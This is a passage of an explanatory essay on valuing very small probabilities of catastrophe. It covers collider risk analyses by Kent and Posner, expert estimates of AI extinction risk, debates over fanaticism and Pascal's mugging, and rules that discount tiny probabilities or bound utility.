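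Kent's proposed standard is harder to defend. British rules for nuclear waste aimed to keep the risk to the most exposed people below one in a million a year. Kent assumes there are about five such people and applies the same limit on expected deaths to the world's population, which gives a maximum extinction risk of 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. At $10 million a life, the expected harm at that limit is $60 a year. Almost any useful experiment would be worth that much, so the standard effectively ignores the benefits. Kent acknowledges that a cost-benefit analysis might find it too strict.

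### Posner's calculation

Richard Posner did count the benefits, in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. The legal scholar Edward Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, reviewed the book and checked its calculations. Posner started with 6 billion deaths, doubled them to allow for future lives, and valued each at $50,000:

6 billion × 2 × $50,000 = $600 trillion

Posner put the chance of a strangelet disaster at 1 in 10 million a year, which makes the expected harm $60 million a year. Over ten years, with a 3% discount rate, that comes to about $500 million. He had put RHIC's benefits at $250 million a year, which would exceed its costs by $400 million in total. Including the risk turned this gain into a loss of $100 million.

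Posner's figure of 1 in 10 million combines the CERN figure of 1 in 500 million a year with an early Brookhaven figure of 1 in 5 million. Their simple average is almost exactly 1 in 10 million, and 99% of it comes from the Brookhaven figure. Both figures were upper bounds, so Posner was treating an average of upper bounds as an estimate.

Parson shows how easily the conclusion reverses. With the CERN bound alone, the cost of the risk falls from $500 million to about $10 million, but an ordinary value of a life would raise it by a factor of 40 to 100, depending on how the analyst adjusts for differences in wealth across the world. The table combines the two changes.

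| Risk per year | Value of a life | Cost of the risk over ten years | RHIC's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | Posner's $50,000 | $500 million | –$100 million |
| 1 in 500 million | Posner's $50,000 | $10 million | +$390 million |
| 1 in 500 million | 40 to 100 times higher | $400 million to $1 billion | $0 to –$600 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 40 to 100 times higher | $20 billion to $50 billion | –$20 billion to –$50 billion |

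Changing the period the risk covers has a similar effect. *The End of the World As We Know It?*, Hemel's article in the Harvard student newspaper, gives Posner's 1 in 10 million as the risk over the whole decade. The expected cost would then be about $50 million, and RHIC would pass the cost-benefit test by $350 million.

The benefits are uncertain too. Lowering them from $250 million to $200 million a year eliminates the $400 million even without counting the risk from strangelets, and Posner suspected that the true benefits were close to zero. Parson thought the calculation was useful mainly because it forced people to ask what such research was worth to society. He doubted that it could settle the decision, which he saw as a choice between prudence and the pursuit of knowledge. The physicists Hemel interviewed rejected the calculation because they considered the risk to be zero for all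 practical purposes.

### The $50,000 life

Posner normally accepted values of a few million dollars per life, but he cut them a hundredfold for risks below one in a million. Parson finds none of his three reasons for this persuasive.

Posner first noted that studies of people's choices don't cover such tiny risks. Parson replies that they hardly could, because even at $5 million a life the sums involved would be a few dollars or less. The lack of data isn't evidence that the value is lower. Posner also argued that people tend to ignore very small risks. They do ignore some, but they often overestimate small risks that are unfamiliar, dreaded or out of their control, as the end of the world is. Finally, Posner noted that the value per unit of risk changes when risks are large, and suggested that it might also change when they are tiny. But the theory that predicts the change at high risks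 also predicts a constant value below about 1 in 1,000, as in the model of lifetime wealth above.

Hemel finds Posner's view fairly intuitive, since someone who ignores a risk won't ask for payment to bear it. The view may describe how people behave, but it gives strange results when a government uses it to compare disasters. Posner valued an asteroid strike that kills everyone at $600 trillion. For a smaller and likelier strike that kills 1.5 billion people, he used $2 million a life. That comes to $3,000 trillion, so by his figures the smaller disaster is five times as bad as human extinction.

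Posner used the low value only to get a lower bound for the two least likely disasters, and he concluded that more protection against both was justified. As Parson notes, an ordinary value would have strengthened that conclusion.

### Working backwards from spending

When nobody knows the probability of a disaster, Posner suggests working out what probability current spending implies. His "inverse" method divides society's yearly spending on preventing the disaster by the loss it would cause. If the result is far below any plausible probability, society is probably spending too little.

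In 2004 the United States was spending about $4 million a year on the asteroid threat. For the smaller strike:

$4 million ÷ $3,000 trillion = 1 in 750 million

The estimated probability of the smaller strike was about 1 in 250,000 a year, 3,000 times higher than the spending implied. For the larger strike, the same spending implied a probability of 1 in 150 million, fairly close to the scientific estimates of 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100 million, but that result depended on valuing a life at $50,000. Spending later rose, and Insurance Journal (2017) compared spending of $50 million a year with an expected loss from the smaller strike of $12 billion a year, 240 times as much.

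The method needs only a rough idea of the probability. An analyst who is sure that a risk is above 1 in a million a year can see that spending based on 1 in 750 million is too low, without knowing whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

Its weakness, as Parson explains, is that it compares total spending with the total expected loss, when the right amount depends on what the *next* dollar would achieve. Suppose that each 1% increase in spending lowers the probability by a%. The best amount is then:

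spending = a × probability × loss

The inverse method assumes that a equals 1, meaning that a 1% increase in spending reduces the risk by 1%. If it reduced the risk by only 0.1%, society should spend a tenth of the expected loss. For asteroids in 2004, $4 million would have been enough only if a was about 1/3,000, which is surely too low, because better telescopes could reduce the risk by more than that.

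Deciding which spending to count is also difficult. Posner compared $2 billion a year of US spending on biodefence with a $1,000 trillion loss from an attack that killed 100 million Americans, which implies a probability of 1 in 500,000. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* objects that intelligence work, medical research and communications also protect against such an attack. Its guess is that counting all of these would raise the implied probability to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. That would mean counting $100 billion to $1 trillion a year as spending on preventing bioterrorism, which seems far too much, since most of that spending has other purposes.

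Inferring a probability from spending on prevention is of little use for RHIC. Posner said that nobody was spending anything to reduce the strangelet risk, which implies a probability of zero. But the obvious way to reduce the risk was to leave the collider off, and that depends on whether to permit the experiment, not on how much to spend.

### When the safety argument might be wrong

All the collider bounds assume that the argument behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the chance of a mistake in the argument may be much larger than the probability it reports. The full probability has two parts:

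P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety report estimates the risk of human extinction at one in a billion. If we value each of the world's 8.2 billion lives at $10 million, the expected harm is $82 million. Now suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction if it does. This adds a one-in-a-million risk and raises the expected harm to about $82 billion, nearly all of it from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

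A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Careful work with high stakes can fail too. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

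The CERN team's argument about RHIC needed around 30 steps. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. That possibility would add more risk than the reported 2 in a billion a year, unless the chance of disaster given an error was below about 1 in 1.5 million.

In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the earlier safety arguments. Even if collisions destroyed most planets, everyone alive to study the question would be living on one that had survived. The Earth's survival is therefore weak evidence that such collisions are safe. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still got an upper bound on the risk of less than one in a trillion a year, which is lower than the CERN team's.

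The rise from $82 million to $82 billion in the numerical example depends on an invented number, the 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. If that chance were one in a million, the full probability would be only 2 in a billion and the expected harm $164 million. Ord and colleagues accept that it is the hardest part to estimate. In the Brookhaven panel's case, the theoretical arguments are the reason to expect a low value, because a disaster would still need all four unlikely conditions even if every argument from the Moon and the stars failed.

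An error could make the true risk lower than the reported one, but a reported risk of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and much more room to rise. Critics have also objected that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way for a pencil to end the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous and the two possibilities cancel out. Strangelets were different because physicists could describe how the disaster would happen.

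Having several independent arguments reduces the problem. A 2008 safety study of CERN's Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed certain stars. If each argument had a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. The arguments share some physics, so the true chance is higher. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the study, once spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A physical theory may well give such a number, but no human argument is reliable enough to justify using it as the actual risk.

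### Estimates for AI

Advanced AI has no natural precedent comparable to the billions of cosmic-ray collisions that the Moon has survived, and no established theory predicts how a system more capable than people would behave. The published probabilities are mostly expert judgements, and they vary widely. Andrew Leigh's 2026 range, from zero to 20% or more, implies an expected loss of anywhere from zero to $16,400 trillion or more.

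The largest survey of researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Others were asked about the chance of this happening because humans couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, but mentioning a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine.

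A 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute produced lower estimates. Its AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while its "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events, gave 0.38%. Both the survey and the tournament predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

The format of a question can matter more than who answers it. In a related experiment, the institute asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they saw examples of very unlikely events and answered in the form "1 in X". People evidently struggle to express tiny probabilities as percentages, but the examples may also have pulled their answers down.

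The table converts these medians into dollars, using $10 million a life and 8.2 billion people.

| Who answered, and about what | Median | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates, any cause, "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | $5.5 billion |
| Superforecasters, AI | 0.38% | $312 trillion |
| AI experts in the tournament, AI | 3% | $2,460 trillion |
| Graduates, any cause, percentages | 5% | $4,100 trillion |
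| AI researchers, AI | 5% | $4,100 trillion |
| AI researchers, loss of control of AI | 10% | $8,200 trillion |

The higher totals overstate what people would pay. In the model of lifetime wealth, someone facing a 5% risk of death would pay about a quarter less than simple multiplication gives. The researchers' answers also include disempowerment, which some or all of humanity might survive.

The median may be the wrong number to use, because an expected value requires an average of the possible probabilities, weighted by how credible each one is. In the researchers' survey, the mean answer to the general question was about 16%, three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. Someone who finds one in a million and one in ten equally credible should use their average, about 5%, which gives $4,100 trillion. The midpoint on a scale of powers of ten is about 1 in 3,000, which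 would give $26 trillion. As with Posner's average of the two collider bounds, the higher estimate determines almost the entire result, so justifying a much smaller figure requires a good reason to give that estimate very little weight.

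## The case for counting a tiny probability in full

The totals so far all come from multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, however small. The usual defence of this rule is that someone who faces the same gamble many thousands of times, and always takes the option with the higher expected value, will almost certainly end up better off. An insurer can rely on that, but humanity can't gamble again after it dies out. Decision theorists who still multiply in such cases need arguments about single choices. They have several good ones, but these lead to some very strange conclusions.

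### Pascal's mugging

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun. He asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet anyway, and promises to repay him by magic with extra days of happy life. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, who values a thousand such days exactly a thousand times as much as one. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. So the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion days:

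1,000 quadrillion × 1/(10 quadrillion) = 100 happy days

Paying costs Pascal one day, which leaves an expected gain of 99, and he hands over the wallet.

An obvious reply, which Baumann (2009) made in *Counting on numbers*, is that bigger promises deserve less belief. Pascal gives the mugger a 1-in-1,000 chance of repaying the money tenfold and a much lower chance of repaying it 2,000 times over. But this protects him only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows. If a promise 1,000 times larger is only 100 times less likely to be kept, the mugger can still persuade Pascal by promising more.

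Philosophers call Pascal's way of choosing fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the claim that, for any sure good of value v and any probability ε above zero, some finite prize V is large enough that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. For someone who multiplies value by probability, V only has to exceed v/ε. If the sure good is one life saved and the chance is one in a trillion, any prize above a trillion lives is enough.

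The definition covers every probability, however small, so someone who would accept a one-in-a-million chance of a large enough prize, but would never accept a one-in-a-trillion chance however large the prize, is not a fanatic.

*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) also defines a negative version of fanaticism, in which any sure loss is better than a tiny chance of some much larger loss. This is the version that applies to extinction, where people accept a sure loss to avoid an unlikely disaster.

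### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, explain why fanaticism is hard to reject, even though most people want to reject it immediately. They imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 0.1% chance of failing. He then offers a hundred years for another 0.1% cut in the chance of success, and so on.

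| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 1 followed by 693 zeros | 50% |
| 13,809 | 1 followed by 13,809 zeros | 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so someone who maximizes expected value accepts every trade and almost certainly dies that night.

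Suppose each ticket is better than the one before. If "better than" is transitive, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, then the last ticket is better than the first. The dying person should then give up a sure year for a chance of less than 1 in 10²¹. The devil could keep offering tickets until the chance fell below any given level. Beckstead and Thomas call this result recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism.

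To avoid it, the person has to refuse a trade at some point, however much it would increase the prize. This means that at that point no increase makes up for a 0.1% cut in the prize's probability, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Refusing a tenfold increase is not enough, because the devil can offer a billionfold increase instead. Making the cuts smaller doesn't help either, because the devil can reach the same end with more trades.

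The remaining option is to agree that every trade is an improvement but deny that the last ticket is better than the first, which means giving up transitivity. A few philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, have argued for this. Without transitivity, comparing the tickets two at a time is not enough to decide which one to keep.

Timidity is fairly easy to accept about one's own life, since a billion happy years may seem about as good as ten billion. In Francis's *Summary* of the paper, each ticket instead saves ten times as many *other people* as the one before. Timidity is then much harder to accept, because it implies that at some point no number of extra people saved could justify a 0.1% cut in the chance of saving them.

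Beckstead and Thomas also have an argument that uses only small, concrete improvements. Suppose a raffle ticket gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. Someone offers to raise the prize to 10,000 people, but if the ticket wins, there is a 1% chance that the rescue partly fails and saves only 999. The new ticket is surely better, because a win will almost certainly save ten times as many people and at worst will save one fewer. The next change raises the prize to 100,000 and lowers the number saved in a failure to 998. After a thousand such changes, the ticket offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and saves no one if the rescue fails. A timid person who prefers the original ticket has to say which of the thousand changes made it worse.

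### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson goes further and argues that fanaticism is true. He begins with a donor who can give $2,000 either to a malaria charity, which would certainly save one life, or to speculative research on computing with an exotic form of matter. The second gift would have a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. Wilkinson shares the intuition that the donor should save the life, but he doesn't trust it, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one experiment, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk at all.

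One of his arguments is about scale. Suppose someone thinks that saving 100 people for certain is at least as good as a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number, but that saving *one* person for certain is worse than a one-in-a-billion chance of saving some vast number. Multiplying the numbers of people in the second choice by 100 turns it into the first, so the person reverses their ranking even though the two choices have the same structure. They could avoid this by always preferring the sure thing, however small. But then, for some pair of probabilities as close together as anyone likes, they must consider a tiny benefit at the higher probability at least as good as an astronomical benefit at the lower one.

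His other main arguments concern events that the choice doesn't affect. Beckstead and Thomas give a simple example. Suppose a timid rescuer thinks that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. The rescuer has to choose between two plans while strangers in a distant galaxy face a danger of their own.

| People saved | 9.9% chance | 0.1% chance | 90% chance |
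|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Plan B | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Strangers, under either plan | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan A and strangers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Plan B and strangers | 1,001,000 | 0 | 0 |

Plan B is obviously better than Plan A, since it is 99 times as likely to work and would save 1,000 times as many people. But once the rescuer counts the strangers too, Plan A gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people and Plan B a 9.9% chance of saving 1,001,000. The rescuer can no longer say that Plan B is better, so the choice between two local plans depends on a galaxy that neither plan affects.

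Philosophers call this kind of complaint an Egyptology objection. It began as a complaint against the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average wellbeing. On that view, whether to have a child today depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

In the table, the strangers' luck matches the rescuer's exactly. Wilkinson uses stochastic dominance to get a similar result without that coincidence. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some.

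Suppose the choice is between saving one life for certain and a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving an enormous number. Either way, the total value of the world is uncertain, partly because it includes life in ancient Egypt, and nobody knows how good that was. For any given level of total value, saving one life gets the world to that level only if everything else falls short by no more than one life. If the chance of that is 1 in 10,000, saving the life adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of reaching the level. The long shot can help if everything else falls short by any amount. If the chance of that is 50%, the long shot adds 1 in 2,000, which is five times as much.

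If the uncertainty about Egypt is wide enough and has fat tails, meaning that extreme values become rarer only slowly, the long shot has the better chance of reaching any given level of value. It is then the better option, even for people who would refuse it if they knew exactly what had happened in Egypt.

The Indology objection instead uses uncertainty about the Indus Valley civilisation, a Bronze Age society about which archaeologists know less. If years of digging could resolve this uncertainty completely, opponents of fanaticism would know that, whatever the archaeologists found, they would then judge the long shot no better than the sure thing. But they would have to judge it better until the digging was finished. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

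Wilkinson also cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who argues that people's actual uncertainty about how much life the universe contains is great enough to make many long shots with chances as low as one in a billion, and probably lower, worth taking. If he is right, even someone who rejects fanaticism has a reason to take a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a large enough disaster.

### Fanaticism's own paradoxes

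The St Petersburg game is a problem for fanatics. Someone flips a coin until it lands heads. The prize is two lives saved if that happens on the first flip, four on the second, eight on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds one life to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4 and so on), so the total is infinite. A fanatic who ranks options by expected value therefore prefers the game to saving any finite number of lives for certain. Since every possible prize is finite, they prefer the game to each of its own results, and would swap whatever they won for another game.

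Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories in general run into a version of this problem and also lead to an obsession with infinity. If a tiny chance of some finite prize is better than a sure thing, so is the same chance of an infinite prize. A civilisation that followed a reckless theory might spend nearly all its resources pursuing something infinitely good that it was almost certain it could never achieve, and neglect the excellent society it could have built.

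Russell uses a St Petersburg game against the arguments *for* fanaticism. The galaxy example seems to rest on separability, the principle that unaffected events elsewhere never change which of two options is better. His table, shortened here, describes three lotteries for creating happy lives. An extra coin determines which half of the table applies, and the ordinary coin flips determine the column.

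| | Extra coin heads: 1st, 2nd, 3rd flip | Extra coin tails: 1st, 2nd, 3rd flip |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 4, 8 … | 2, 4, 8 … |
| X | 1, 1, 1 … | 3, 7, 15 … |
| Y | 3, 7, 15 … | 1, 1, 1 … |
| X and Y together | 4, 8, 16 … | 4, 8, 16 … |
| Two copies of W | 4, 8, 16 … | 4, 8, 16 … |

X gives a 1/2 chance of one life, a 1/4 chance of three and a 1/8 chance of seven. W gives one more life at each of these chances, so it is better than X. For the same reason, W is better than Y. If separability holds, then W here and another W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But the last two rows are identical. Separability therefore conflicts with stochastic dominance, at least if only the number of happy lives matters.

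The Indology argument has a similar problem. It relies on a principle that Russell calls negative reflection: if one option would be no better than another whatever someone learned, it is no better now. Consider two independent St Petersburg games, one with slightly larger prizes. The one with larger prizes is better, by stochastic dominance. But its result, once known, will be a finite number of lives, which is no better than the other game before it is played. A fanatic therefore violates negative reflection too, and the principle counts against fanaticism.

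Narrower principles can rescue both arguments. Limiting separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes, for example, removes the contradiction and still supports fanaticism. But Russell doubts that anyone has good reason to believe the narrow principle except as part of the broad one that failed. Wilkinson concedes in a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, that the simple Egyptology argument is unsound, but maintains that a more careful version works.

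A critic of fanaticism can therefore choose which premise to reject:

| Premise | What a critic who rejects it has to accept |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | Every trade can be an improvement although the last ticket is no better than the first |
| Stochastic dominance | An option can have better chances at some levels of value, worse chances at none, and still not be better |
| Separability for simple gambles | Distant events that nobody affects can change which option is better |
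| Background independence, which is separability for events known for certain | Even settled facts about ancient Egypt can change which option is better |
| Compensation: a large enough gain in one place can offset any loss in another | A galaxy can run out of room for further value |
| Comparability | A long shot can be neither better than a sure thing, nor worse, nor equally good |

Russell doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and says every consistent view he has found is very strange. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that refusing all fanatical gambles conflicts with some modest principles, including that preferences shouldn't be circular. With experts this divided, a budget-holder would be unwise to rely on a figure that is right only if fanaticism is true, or to dismiss one merely because the probability behind it is small.

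### Is the extinction figure a mugging?

If each life is valued at $10 million, removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is worth $82 billion, counting only people now alive. Suppose a programme could remove that risk for $20 billion. The same money would save 2,000 people for certain if it were spent on ordinary safety measures that cost $10 million per life saved. The programme would save 8,200 people in expectation, although there is a 99.9999% chance that it would make no difference.

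Accepting it doesn't require fanaticism. The stakes are finite, and the programme costs $2.44 for each person protected from a one-in-a-million chance of death. Governments already regulate risks that small, as in the British limit for nuclear waste that Kent applied to colliders. The programme saves more lives in expectation because it could save about four million times as many as the sure alternative. That ratio is far smaller than the one in Pascal's mugging, where the mugger had to offer a billion billion times what was in the wallet.

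But the comparison with ordinary safety rules has a weakness, because those rules almost certainly save some lives, while removing an extinction risk saves either everyone or no one.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill defend giving great weight to the far future. They compare acting on a tiny probability to wearing a seat belt, which nobody calls fanatical. The essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects that people wear seat belts as a lifelong policy. The lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, so the policy protects against a substantial risk even though a single drive is very safe.

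But extinction risks can also add up. If the world permitted 100 activities a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the total risk over a century would be about 1%. A government that ignored each activity because its risk was tiny would be accepting the same odds of extinction as a driver's lifetime odds of dying in a crash. The objection is stronger when the hazard really is a one-off.

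The kind of danger also matters. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek contrasts a stranger who offers to save a quadrillion people by magic with a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles on a particular morning. Even if the two offers have the same expected value, only the magic would overturn our understanding of how the world works. Kaczmarek argues that people may ignore such outlandish possibilities but not ordinary long shots. An asteroid strike is plainly an ordinary long shot. Strangelets were a less clear case because they depended on several unproven ideas in physics, though they didn't require magic.

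Kaczmarek's test is less useful when the story is plausible but the probability is absurdly small. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint of beer and appeals only to the tiny chance that an everyday act could change humanity's long-term future. Russell discusses a serious argument of the same form. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that lowering the risk to humanity's future by 1 in 10²⁴ would do more good than saving 100,000 lives. The table compares a reduction of that size with the $20 billion programme, using Newberry's estimate of 10²⁹ future people.

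| | The $20 billion programme | A case like Bostrom's |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the risk | 1 in a million | 1 in 10²⁴ |
| Lives at stake | 8.2 billion | 10²⁹ |
| Expected lives saved | 8,200 | 100,000 |
| Value at $10 million a life | $82 billion | $1 trillion |
| Value if only living people count | $82 billion | Less than a hundred-thousandth of a cent |

Bostrom's case looks 12 times as valuable if we only multiply. But almost all of that value comes from people who may never exist, and nobody could measure a change in risk of 1 in 10²⁴. An analyst could hardly tell whether a project would lower the risk by that much or raise it.

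Many real proposals fall between these two cases. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper discusses whether it would be fanatical to spend $1 billion on making advanced AI safe for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is extinction and only people alive today count, the money saves 82,000 lives in expectation, or one for every $12,200, which is far below $10 million a life. But if a malaria charity could keep saving a life for every $2,000, as in Wilkinson's example, the same money would save 500,000 people.

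The AI spending would match that only if at least 50 billion lives were at stake. The 8.2 billion people alive today, plus the 55 billion further births expected if the risk stayed constant at Ord's estimate, would be enough. The case for the AI spending therefore depends on counting some future people, but not astronomical numbers of them.

When the number of possible future people is vast, even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction has troubling implications. With 10²⁹ future people at stake, removing that risk saves 10²³ lives in expectation. Someone who judged plans only by expected lives saved would have to approve one that removed the risk by killing 8 billion people, as long as the survivors could rebuild.

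## Rules that give tiny probabilities less weight

An expected-value calculation prices a one-in-a-million risk of extinction at $82 billion. Anyone who thinks that is too high can change how much weight the probability gets, how bad they take the outcome to be, or how they combine the two. The oldest proposal is to ignore very small probabilities altogether.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714 as a way out of the St Petersburg game. Its supporters have never agreed on what counts as small. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, lists three thresholds:

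| Proposed by | Ignore probabilities below | Value of a one-in-a-million extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1777 | 1 in 10,000 | $0 |
| Condorcet, 1785 | 1 in 144,768 | $0 |
| Monton, 2019 | 1 in 2 quadrillion | $82 billion |

The highest threshold is 200 billion times the lowest. Buffon and Condorcet based theirs on everyday risks that people ignore. The philosopher Bradley Monton based his on what the St Petersburg game could reasonably be worth, which is roughly 50 lives under his threshold.

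The simplest rule gives no weight to any outcome whose probability is below the threshold. Its results depend on how finely someone divides up the outcomes. Suppose the chance of extinction in the coming year is 1 in 1,000. The chance of extinction on any particular day is then less than 3 in a million, so a person with Buffon's threshold who lists the days separately can ignore all 365.

Tail discounting avoids this problem. It puts an outcome in the bad tail if the chance of anything *that bad or worse* is below the threshold, and in the good tail if the chance of anything that good or better is below it. It then drops both tails and takes the expected value of what is left, using the full expected value only to break ties. Dividing extinction into days makes no difference, because the rule adds up the chances of all equally bad outcomes.

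Tail discounting adds up the chances of extinction from all causes. If a particle collider were the only thing that could kill everyone, a rule with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would ignore its one-in-a-million risk. But if other dangers already put the chance of extinction at 1 in 100, extinction is no longer in the tail, and the collider's extra one in a million counts in full, at $82 billion. Tail discounting therefore doesn't justify ignoring small extinction risks for anyone who accepts even the lower expert estimates of extinction risk from AI.

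Barrett prefers a rule he calls difference-making discounting, similar to views that the philosophers Petra Kosonen and Pietro Cibinel have considered. The rule first subtracts what would have happened anyway, then ignores the very unlikely extremes of the difference that remains. A programme that removes a one-in-a-million risk has a 99.9999% chance of making no difference. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the rule gives the programme no value, however dangerous the rest of the world is.

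### A thousand small risks

Suppose 1,000 projects each carry an independent one-in-a-million risk of extinction. A regulator who ignores anything below 1 in 100,000 approves them all. The combined risk is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000 ≈ 1/1,000

which comes to $82 trillion of expected harm. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* has the same problem with seat belts. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death. A driver who wears a belt for risks of that size, but ignores anything much smaller, would belt up for one 500-mile drive and go without for 500 drives of a mile each.

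Under difference-making discounting, the regulator would approve all 1,000 projects for trivial benefits and then spend up to $82 trillion to stop them. Each approved project becomes part of what would happen anyway, so the risk added by the next one is again small enough to ignore. But cancelling all 1,000 would cut the risk by 1 in 1,000, which is well above the threshold.

Barrett gives a small-scale version of this circle, with a threshold of about 5%. Someone who is sure of $1 million accepts a 5% chance of losing it in return for a $50 bonus, then accepts the same deal again. They now face a 10% risk, which is above the threshold, so they pay to get back to where they started.

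Monton replies that people should judge repeated choices together. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* turns this into a running total, under which people ignore each small risk until the sum reaches the threshold, then count the whole sum. The first nine developers would pay nothing, and the tenth, whose project brings the total to 1 in 100,000, would owe $820 billion. That would be unfair, since the tenth project is no more dangerous than the first. It would also make every developer hurry to be among the first nine. Monton also suggests reducing the weight gradually as probabilities approach the threshold. The charge would then rise less abruptly, but this doesn't settle who should pay.

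Someone also has to decide which choices belong in the same running total. One regulator can add up its own permits, but there may be nobody keeping count for 1,000 laboratories in 50 countries. The essay applies the same reasoning to charity, where a $10 donation has a negligible effect on extinction risk by itself but could be part of a trillion-dollar effort by humanity. A commenter objects that one donor has little influence over what humanity does. This objection seems right for donors, but it is much weaker for a government, whose decisions set a precedent for hundreds of later ones.

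### A floor under the harm

Another approach, bounded utility, leaves probabilities unchanged but limits how much an outcome can matter by setting a maximum and a minimum utility. The rule is still to maximise expected utility. How much a small risk of extinction counts then depends on how close the utility of extinction is to the minimum.

A simple formula shows this. Let the harm from n deaths be

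$10 million × k × (1 − e^(−n/k))

Each of the first deaths then counts for $10 million, and the harm levels off once the toll passes k. Choosing k is a value judgement that wage studies can't settle.

| Harm levels off around (k) | Greatest possible harm | One-in-a-million extinction risk | A billion deaths, as a share of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million deaths | $10 trillion | $10 million | 100% |
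| 1 billion deaths | $10,000 trillion | $10 billion | 63% |
| 100 billion deaths | $1,000,000 trillion | $79 billion | 13% |
| Never | No limit | $82 billion | 12% |

In the first row, extinction and any disaster that kills 100 million people are both close to the lowest value on the scale. A budget-holder using that scale would spend nearly all the money on preventing the smaller disasters, because they are much more likely. Under plain expected value, a disaster that kills 100 million people has to be 82 times as likely as extinction to matter as much.

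Near the floor, the rule also encourages desperate gambles. On the second row's figures, someone following the rule would swap a war certain to kill half of humanity for a 98% chance of extinction and a 2% chance that nobody dies. They would also value saving the last 4.1 billion people at only about $40,000 a life. Few people would want their government to reason like this.

The obvious fix is to set the floor far below extinction, as in the third row. The people alive today then count almost fully, and the floor mainly affects the enormous estimates of future lives. With 10²⁹ future people at stake, the expected harm from a one-in-a-million risk is $1 trillion, whereas simple multiplication gives $10³⁰.

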